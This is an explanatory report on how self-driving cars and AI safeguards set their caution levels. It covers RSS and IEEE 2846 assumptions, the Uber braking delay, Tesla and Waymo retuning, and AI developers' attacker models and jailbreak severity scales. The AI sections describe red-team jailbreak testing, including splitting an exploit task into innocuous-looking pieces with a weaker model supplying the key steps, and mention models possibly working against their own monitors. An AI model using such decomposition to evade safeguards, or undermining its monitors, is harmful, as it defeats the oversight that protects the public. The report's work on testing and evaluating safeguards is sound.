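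The proposed remedy is to divide the conditions in which a car may drive into many small compartments, such as dry flat road or icy hill. Each compartment has its own bounds, within which engineers can prove the car safe. The car keeps a short gap on dry road and a longer one when it has reason to expect ice, such as on a bridge in near-freezing weather. A developer could limit a new car to below 20 km/h in most conditions, then raise the limit as engineers validate each compartment.

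The paper concedes that this may look like moving the uncertainty from one place to another. It does usefully separate what can be proved from what must be guessed, but it also gives the car something much like a classifier's cutoff, because somebody has to decide how likely ice must be before the car changes compartment. A car that changes too readily will drive needlessly slowly on dry roads, while one that changes too late will follow at a dry-road distance on ice, where the proof for dry roads doesn't apply. The paper left the mathematics of these changes to future work.

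### Who supplies the numbers

Mobileye wanted regulators to set the values, but the main technical standard, IEEE 2846, leaves most of that work to developers. IEEE, an international engineering association, published the standard in April 2022. It contains a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model such as RSS.

In an overview of the standard, IEEE (2022) sets out these assumptions scenario by scenario. For a car following another vehicle, the developer must assume an upper limit on how hard the vehicle ahead will brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the developer must assume limits on walking speed, on how fast the person changes direction and on reaction time. The overview gives each limit as a symbol without a value, and it lists methods for checking a safety model without giving pass or fail criteria. One developer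 could assume that the vehicle ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s² and another could assume 12 m/s², and both could say that they had considered the required assumption.

IEEE has since added an amendment, 2846a-2025, and a companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024. According to the working group's May 2026 status report (IEEE, 2026), the amendment covers additional scenarios and road users. To help fill in the missing numbers, the companion guide describes ways to identify suitable values for a given situation, update them as the situation changes and check how the safety model behaves with them, but the developer still has to choose the values.

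Eight companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, had votes in the working group in May 2026. Regulators such as the US Department of Transportation attended occasionally as observers. Weast, the Intel engineer who co-wrote the analysis of icy valleys, chaired the group for its first two years. When he stepped down in 2022, Francesca Favaro of Waymo became acting chair (IEEE, 2022). The people choosing the assumptions know the subject, but most work for companies whose cars will be affected by them.

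Government rules contain a few figures. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that steer and control a car's speed on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. IEEE's overview cites this threshold as a precedent for regulators deciding what is foreseeable. The precedent is weak, because the threshold separates ordinary from emergency braking by the automated car itself and sets no limit on how hard the car ahead might brake. The regulation is stricter about the car ahead, requiring the system to avoid hitting it even if it brakes as hard as it physically can, unless it has just cut in too close.

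For cars that cut in, the United Nations chose numbers that work much like RSS parameters. The system must avoid a collision if it has enough time to react for 0.35 seconds and then brake at 6 m/s² until it matches the other car's speed. If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the system must avoid a collision whenever the gap is more than about 12 m and the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The regulation does not require the system to avoid a crash at shorter distances.

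The regulation also sets a minimum following distance for speeds up to 60 km/h. At 50 km/h it is 20.8 m, about half of what Intel's defaults would require. This may still be enough. By the RSS formula, a car that reacts in half a second and isn't accelerating can avoid hitting the car ahead by braking at about 4.1 m/s², even if that car brakes at 10 m/s². The shorter distance mainly reflects more confidence in the automated car itself.

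The drafting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists feedback from associations of vehicle makers and parts suppliers on the proposed deceleration thresholds, dated January 2020. A year later, Korea's expert noted that the regulation had taken its reference values for deceleration from an existing UN regulation on car brakes, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

IEEE's overview quotes a German rule that lets developers of autonomous vehicles assume that vehicles in front slow down at no more than 10 m/s². The quotation dates from January 2022, five months before the German transport ministry issued its final ordinance on such vehicles, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022).

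A limit of 10 m/s² covers most braking on public roads, but not all. Intel gives 12 m/s² as the maximum for modern cars. In the worked example, a follower that assumes 10 m/s² keeps a gap of 96 m, but it would need about 104 m if the leader braked at 12. If everything else also went as badly as the formula allows, the follower would hit the stationary leader at about 28 km/h. In practice it would probably stop in time, because a car in good condition on a dry road can brake much harder than the 4 m/s² that the designers guarantee. The low figure for the follower's brakes makes up for the somewhat optimistic figure for the leader's. Anyone who raised the follower's figure from 4 to 6 because its brakes are obviously better than 4 would remove that protection and might not notice.

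The newest international rules rely more on the manufacturer's own argument. On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulation centres on requiring manufacturers to supply a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. A manufacturer that assumes a particular limit on other drivers' braking would presumably have to defend that assumption in its safety case.

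### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Nearly all of these documents depend on some idea of what is reasonable to expect. IEEE defines "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". That definition seems sensible for a car that brakes hard, but it is harder to apply to a child who may be standing behind a parked van.

Children run out from behind vans at a rate measurable from accident statistics, so the event is foreseeable under the definition. But few vans have a child behind them, and the definition sets no rate below which a car may ignore the possibility. Koopman and colleagues point out that if cars treated every parked vehicle as hiding a child about to run out, the result would be constant gridlock.

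Suppose a car passes a row of vans with 1.5 m to spare, reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². A child walks out at 1.5 m/s and so takes one second to reach the car's path. If the child appears far enough ahead, the car can stop. If the child appears very close, the front of the car has gone past before the child gets there. Between these two cases there may be a range of distances at which the car can neither stop nor get past. The range disappears only if the car's stopping distance is no longer than the distance it covers in one second. At speed v, this means

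0.5v + v²/12 ≤ v

or v ≤ 6 m/s, about 22 km/h.

The answer depends heavily on how fast the designers assume the child is moving. IEEE's overview lists speeds from published studies, including averages of 1.5 m/s at crossings without signals and 1.8 m/s for jaywalkers. At 1.8 m/s, the car's top speed falls to about 14 km/h. The same jaywalking study recorded a maximum of 4.6 m/s. A child running that fast would reach the car's path in a third of a second, before the car had begun to brake, so no speed above zero would guarantee safety. The list also includes a running speed of 12.4 m/s, roughly that of the fastest sprinter ever timed. IEEE 2846 covers road users hidden from view at intersections, but it leaves the developer to decide which of these speeds are reasonable to expect.

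The UN lane-keeping regulation mostly avoids the problem of hidden pedestrians by limiting the system to roads where pedestrians are not allowed. It does cover a pedestrian crossing in plain view at no more than 5 km/h, but it requires the car to avoid a collision only when the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h. The regulation requires more caution about hidden cars. Before an ordinary lane change, a system that detects nothing behind it in the next lane must assume that a car is at the edge of its sensor range, approaching at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

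The regulation also requires more generally that the system not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The second condition doesn't settle the case of the child either, because whether the collision was preventable depends on the speed the developer chose earlier, when no child was visible. The car in the example needs 23 m to stop from 50 km/h, which is too far to avoid a child who steps out 15 m ahead, but only 10 m from 30 km/h. For situations without a specific requirement, the regulation's benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, who would presumably have slowed down for a row of vans outside a school, but might not have at three in the morning.

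Under RSS, how a car must behave around pedestrians depends on who has priority. On a typical residential street the pedestrian does, so cars must drive accordingly. On a road with a pavement, a car may assume that people on the pavement will stay there. If somebody steps out when the car is too close to stop, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the car is not responsible for the crash. This may be a fair way to assign blame, but a car can satisfy it and still hit people whom a slower car would have missed. The rules separately call for care where visibility is limited. Mobileye also gives a crowded school drop-off zone as an example of where drivers should expect children to act unpredictably.

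Koopman and colleagues propose that the car adjust its expectations to the evidence. In the middle of the night, it would treat a hidden child as unlikely and drive normally. With children nearby, it would become more cautious. If a ball rolled into the street, it would slow to a crawl, expecting a child to follow. Most drivers would agree about the ball, but it is harder to decide how cautious the car should be on an ordinary afternoon, with a few children on the pavement and a long row of parked vans.

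## How driving software was retuned once it was on the road

Developers often adjust how cautious their driving software is after the cars are already in traffic. Uber, Tesla and Waymo have each done so, and US safety agencies have documented much of what followed. Over-cautious cars also cause harm by blocking lanes and braking for no reason. A less cautious setting can therefore be safer, but showing that it is safer requires data that companies seldom publish.

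### Uber's one-second delay

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's software was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

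Uber had built a delay into the car's emergency braking. The software treated a situation as an emergency when avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² each second. It then held off braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If braking within those limits could still prevent a crash after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

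Uber told investigators that it had added the delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. The company relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | The classification switched between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
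| 1.5 | 44 mph | The software planned to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software recognised an emergency and the delay began |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ended, and the alert sounded |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator took the steering wheel |

Faults in detection and prediction used up 4.4 seconds before the delay, which was most of the lost time. Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

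When the delay began, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian and could not have stopped in time within Uber's braking limits, since stopping from 43 mph at 7 m/s² takes about 27 m. Without the delay, braking would still have built up slowly, and by a rough calculation the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. If Uber had also let braking build up four times as fast, as it did after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

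The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched that off whenever its software was driving. Volvo and Uber said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test with a motorised dummy also found that a standard Volvo either avoided the collision or slowed down a lot before hitting the dummy.

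That left the operator. For about a third of the time the car was moving, she had been looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it cut this to one after introducing a simpler tablet for logging events. The smaller crews let it run more test vehicles. Each decision had a reason, but together they left one person as the only protection in the emergencies where the software held back.

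Press reports suggested a commercial motive as well. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites reporting that Uber had made its braking less sensitive to unidentified objects and was rushing to offer paid rides in Arizona by the end of the year. The claim about sensitivity came from two anonymous sources, so it is weaker evidence than what Uber told investigators about the system's design.

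The delay could in principle have made the car safer by preventing needless braking. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The count does not show how many of those drivers had been surprised by needless braking. Judging the delay would require knowing how often it cancelled a false alarm, how often it held back braking for a real hazard, and how badly each event could have ended. Uber's driving logs were the obvious place to find this, since its fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

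After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it, and reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. That is mildly encouraging, but by then Uber was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph and had improved the detector. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. With that much warning, the car would not have needed an emergency stop, so the delay would hardly have mattered.

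### Tesla's rolling stops and driver profiles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and follows a route, but the driver must supervise it. In October 2020 Tesla sent early users a software update that let the car roll through some stop signs. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US car safety regulator, the car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). It could do so only if the driver had enabled the function in the FSD profile settings, visibility was good, the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road at the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

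The filing gives no reason for adding the function, though many human drivers do the same thing. NHTSA met with Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss it. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars, which it did by disabling the function remotely. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, responded that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

He may have been right about the crash record, since Tesla knew of no collisions after 15 months. But as with a classifier's clean test, that record means little unless we know how many rolling stops the cars made. A clean record over 10 million stops would be reassuring, but 10,000 would be far too few for something a driver does several times a day. Tesla could presumably have counted the stops, but the filing doesn't give the number. The conditions for a rolling stop also depended on the car detecting people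 nearby, so the function was most dangerous when the detector missed someone. A complete stop would have given both the car and the driver more time to notice that person.

A year after that recall, FSD still had problems at junctions, and Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the software. Fortune (2023) listed problems including driving straight on from turn-only lanes, failing to stop completely and not always obeying speed limits.

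Tesla kept offering drivers a choice of caution settings. By late October 2025, the FSD speed profiles ranged from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", and the faster ones also changed lanes more often. Tesla sets the range, and the driver picks a profile within it. Pedestrians are affected by both choices but have no say in them.

Tesla has both tightened and loosened its settings for driver attention. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings that Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, gives to inattentive drivers, after NHTSA found that the existing controls might not prevent misuse. Two years later, Musk said that FSD would let drivers text at the wheel, depending on traffic. Fewer warnings make the system more pleasant to use, and a driver who gets constant false warnings may learn to ignore them. But a faster driving profile relies more on the driver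 to catch mistakes, so driving profiles and attention warnings need to be tested together.

NHTSA has meanwhile opened several investigations. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million cars and behaviour such as driving through red lights. Condon and Ott (2025) report 58 incidents and nearly two dozen injuries in *Federal probe of Tesla self-driving system after reports of crashes*. NHTSA sent Tesla a formal request for information in December 2025.

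Another investigation concerns how readily the car warns its driver. FSD is supposed to detect when glare, fog or something similar has degraded its view and alert the driver. In March 2026, NHTSA moved its inquiry into failures of this function to a more advanced stage, covering an estimated 3.2 million cars (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). It had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, in the preliminary stage. A late alert might mean that the detector is poor or that the cutoff is set too high, and the crashes alone aren't enough to tell which.

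NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition about Tesla's driverless taxis that the regulator also began considering in October 2026. The evidence so far is thin, consisting of links to three videos supplied by the petitioner, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to open the requested investigation.

Crash counts show that people are dying in cars with these systems engaged, but not whether any setting is responsible. Tesla reported 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) described this as a record. A monthly total can rise because the software has become riskier or because more people are using it. Comparing profiles would require crashes per mile for each profile on similar roads, preferably for the same drivers, since people who choose the Mad Max profile may be riskier drivers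 anyway.

Tesla can probably calculate much of this from its cars' logs, but Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from federal crash records with so much redacted. Even the regulator, NHTSA, has had trouble getting prompt crash reports from Tesla. In August 2025 it opened an audit after finding numerous problems with their timing, according to its *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025).

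### Waymo's assertive driving

In 2025 Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, made its cars more willing to push their way through traffic. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told The Wall Street Journal in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said the change was "really necessary" for expanding in San Francisco because cars that are too passive become disruptive.

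The old behaviour did cause problems. One San Francisco resident had avoided taking Waymos downtown after getting stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture, according to an extract of the article on Human Progress. She now thinks they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, or maybe better. The delay was mainly an inconvenience for her, but a stationary taxi can also hold up an ambulance or push cyclists into the next lane.

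People outside the cars also noticed the change. A pedestrian told the Journal that a Waymo had started accelerating as soon as he was past its front, while he was still in the crosswalk. WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview with the Journal's reporter, mentions abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. These are anecdotes, and a car that moves off behind a pedestrian may startle him without endangering him. Ludwick's remarks don't show which settings Waymo changed or by how much.

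In December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer told The Robot Report that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That comparison supports having Waymos on the road, but it can't show whether the retuning was an improvement. If assertive driving had doubled the rate of these crashes from one-twelfth of the human rate to one-sixth, Waymo's cars would still compare well with human drivers. Waymo's cars had also passed 100 million miles by July 2025, so a figure for their whole record would mostly reflect how they drove before then.

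A fair test would compare the old and new software in the same city, on similar streets and at similar times of day. It should include harm that a hesitant car causes without touching anyone, such as a crash between two drivers trying to get around it. Waymo has its cars' logs and could run both versions at once on different cars. But even a good comparison takes time. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. Suppose the cars have one injury crash per million miles. They would then have about 20 in ten weeks, and a rise or fall of up to about 60% between the ten weeks before the change and the ten weeks after it could be chance. Even with a full year on each side, a difference of up to almost 30% could be chance.

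Developers also count near misses and hard braking because these happen more often than crashes. These measures can mislead when developers change how assertively a car drives. A more assertive car may brake less because other people brake for it.

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo in Georgia passed a stopped bus. In an email the next month, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. Five happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would fix the problem.

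In December, Waymo filed a recall that eventually covered 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. It also mentions features Waymo had designed to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. If those features caused the early departures, an attempt to make the cars less obstructive led them to break a safety rule. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the affected software was first released on August 20, 2025. That timing fits the wider move towards assertive driving, but it does not establish that the retuning caused the violations.

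Waymo had finished installing the remedy in November 2025, before it filed the recall, but the violations continued. The NTSB began investigating an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, and in November NHTSA opened a review of whether the remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents behind that review happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). A later fix may have worked, but citations also depend on somebody recording the violation. Comparing violations per stopped bus encountered before and after each update would be more useful, and Waymo is best placed to do it.

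It is hard to argue that the looser setting was safer here. Waiting behind a school bus takes a few minutes at most, while moving off early endangers children when they are most likely to be in the road.

Waymo also makes its cars cautious in a cruder way, by restricting where and when they drive. In 2026 it found that its software might let cars drive into standing water on faster roads, and it tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy. After a similar problem with closed construction zones, it restricted freeway driving. Such limits protect people even when the software can't recognise the hazard. In 2025, Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined because it believed its software fixes were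 enough.

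## How strong an attacker AI safeguards assume

People who want dangerous help from an AI model try to defeat its safeguards, whereas few drivers try to defeat a self-driving car's safety checks. These attackers vary enormously in skill and resources. A classifier that stops a bored teenager may fail against a professional team with six months to work on it. A developer that calls its safeguards adequate therefore has to say which attacker they are adequate against.

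### What makes an attacker strong

Attackers need knowledge of the harmful subject, such as virology or breaking into software, and skill at jailbreaking, which means getting a guarded model to cooperate. Someone with one of these skills may lack the other. But attackers share jailbreaks, so even a safeguard meant for people with little training has to withstand expert jailbreakers.

An attacker's resources include money, staff, laboratories and access to other AI models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, describes tests of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Dollar figures are easier to compare than phrases like "moderately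 resourced", but an attacker with a larger budget might still jailbreak the Claude and GPT models.

Attackers can make up for a lack of skill by trying many times. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a one in three chance in 400. A developer that quickly bans suspicious accounts can plan for less persistent attackers, provided banned attackers can't open new accounts.

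A classifier cannot stop an employee who can switch it off or copy the model, so developers deal with insiders through security standards. Since 2025, Anthropic's standard has excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. Some safety work, including Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also considers whether a model might work against its own monitors.

### Anthropic's two biological tiers

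Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) defines two tiers of chemical and biological capability. A model reaches the lower tier, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known type of weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

A model reaches the higher tier, CB-2, if it can substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is currently the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

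Anthropic treats Fable 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it says it is hard to be fully confident either way. It judges the model to be below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". To reach that judgement, it asked experts to work with a version of the model without safeguards and score the uplift from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2, which meant help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The experts also reported that the model made order-of-magnitude errors and offered very few new ideas.

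A less reassuring exercise gave five biologists with PhD-level training, each paired with an expert in using language models, 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams that included plant pathology specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Five teams is a very small sample, and the specialists' expertise was not comparable to that of a world-leading weapons designer. Still, the model seems to have closed most of the gap between generalists and specialists, and CB-2 concerns the same kind of substitution at a higher level of expertise.

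An outside critique, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, encourages Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards. A second opinion would be useful because the evidence is so mixed.

The tier doesn't fully determine the safeguards. Anthropic places Fable 5.1 below CB-2 but still restricts biology more tightly on it than on its weaker models. When Anthropic explained Fable 5's biology restrictions in August 2026, it cited sophisticated actors who disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and state weapons programmes that a frontier model could accelerate. These are much stronger attackers than the science graduate in the CB-1 definition.

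### Whom the policies leave out

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also define their thresholds partly by who would get the help. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the wording in force in December 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), both companies have since published or updated fuller frameworks, so some details may have changed.

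| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Making and using a known weapon |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Developing a novel weapon |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
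| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or producing a regulated or novel one without human help |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

Google DeepMind's wording leaves out well-resourced attackers such as state programmes. One reason is that a state can hire experts and build laboratories, so a model may add less to what the state can already do. States are also much harder to keep out.

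OpenAI defines its High level around novices and its Critical level mostly around novel threats, so an expert who wants to make a known weapon faster falls between the two. This gap may not matter much in practice, since a model that greatly speeds up an expert will often help a novice too.

METR quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's higher tier that covered substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)", including help that greatly accelerated existing work. CB-2, the current version, depends on whether the model can replace a rare expert, so a model could greatly speed up a programme that already employs such experts without crossing the threshold.

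Anthropic wrote in its summary of the *Claude Fable 5* system card that the version without the extra safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed the model below CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Under the older wording, uplift of that kind would arguably have counted towards the higher tier.

The definitions above also rely on words open to interpretation, such as "significantly" and "meaningful". Two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a novice had received meaningful help. The Future of Life Institute complains that companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

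### The attackers in the tests

A developer's tests show what its safeguards have actually faced, whereas its policy describes the attackers it worries about. To test Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic used an automated attacker that could call the guarded model up to 400 times. The attacker could see when a safeguard blocked it, and could rewind the conversation and try something else. Anthropic also hired outside testers, including Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs, which ran over 6,700 prompts.

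Seventy-four hours is about two working weeks for one person. That is a reasonable estimate of the effort a determined criminal would make, but a state group could keep several people working for months. Zhang and colleagues note that in 2025 suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in attempts to break into roughly thirty organisations. By September 2026 criminal groups and hacktivists were running similar campaigns.

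Trajectory Labs got no working exploit (attack program) from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational and that Anthropic's policy allows. In four of those sessions, however, they got a working exploit by having a second, weaker model supply the critical steps. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall objective, but in these sessions the testers left it out of their requests to Fable 5.1.

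The importance of those four exploits depends on what the weaker model could have done without Fable 5.1. Anthropic expects that weaker models would produce comparable results unaided, which is plausible because the vulnerabilities were publicly documented. If so, Fable 5.1 added nothing. Testing the weaker model alone, with the same tasks, testers and time, would settle the question.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

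Developers know that some jailbreaks will get through, so they also need a way to decide which ones matter. In the summer of 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Quartz (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on it with Anthropic.

The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. To place a jailbreak on it, an assessor scores four things:

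- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a database attack, of the kind found in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

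Adding the scores lets high and low scores on different axes offset each other. A jailbreak that gives attackers an extraordinary capability may still get a modest total if it is narrow, hard to use and secret. This is one reason assessors may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They may raise it, for example, when a jailbreak exposes a serious new flaw in widely used software, or when the developer has no quick way to fix the problem.

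The floor rule stops a developer from getting a severe jailbreak's rating lowered after it has been scored, but the developer can still dispute the scores. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies already contest the severity of findings from FAR.AI, which he leads. Developers have the most reason to contest the capability gain score, because a zero there decides the outcome by itself.

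Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score for software flaws. It argues that people will find it hard to trust a scale run by the companies whose models it grades, and it favors an independent body instead. It also points out that the draft ignores where the model is running, which matters because a jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that controls a company's servers.

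In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system also grades a jailbreak's scope and ease of deployment. Moving the work from one developer to an industry group may make a shared standard more likely, but the companies would still be grading their own models.

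### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program. Attackers could exploit the flaw to run their own code on other people's servers. When it became public in December 2021, companies around the world rushed to patch it.

Suppose a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been high, but if the technique worked only on this flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, which would have lowered the total. An assessor could then have raised the level, because the discretion is meant for cases such as a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely deployed software.

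Now suppose that someone jailbreaks a current model and it finds the same flaw. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model's output is the same in both cases.

A jailbreak's score can also rise over time, so its severity level is only meaningful with a date attached. A technique that took months of specialist work and that only a trusted researcher knows scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the maximum score if somebody posts it online.

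### Uplift when the baseline keeps rising

The argument for measuring against available tools is that refusing a request doesn't protect anyone if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. If Fable refuses an attacker, the attacker can use a free scanner or another company's model. A defender can switch too, but may lose time or use a worse tool. Anthropic argues that if many widely available models can find a flaw, it is better for Fable to find it as well, so that somebody fixes it. This follows a long-held view among security professionals that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find flaws and disclose them responsibly.

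The problem is that "available tools" includes other AI models. Anthropic's criteria, as quoted by Resilient Cyber, explicitly include weaker models. Whenever any developer releases a stronger model, the baseline rises for everyone, so the next model appears to add less.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of carrying out an attack with the tools already available. Ten developers then release models in turn, and each adds 4 percentage points to that chance. Each developer compares its model with what was available before and truthfully reports an uplift of 4 points, which might be too small to require stronger safeguards. After the tenth release, the attacker's chance of success is 50%, a fivefold increase that no developer decided on. This is the same pattern as drift in a classifier's cutoff, but across an industry.

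A developer's own earlier models can raise the baseline too. Fable 5.1 usually passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 provides no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8. This is a sensible way to judge the new release, but it doesn't show how much uplift Opus 4.8 already provided.

If attackers can jailbreak one company's model for under $300, nearly anyone who wants the model's capabilities can get them. If other companies then counted those capabilities in their baseline for what attackers can already do, the least careful developer would set the standard for the rest. Some companies' frameworks already contain clauses that relax their duties when competitors do less.

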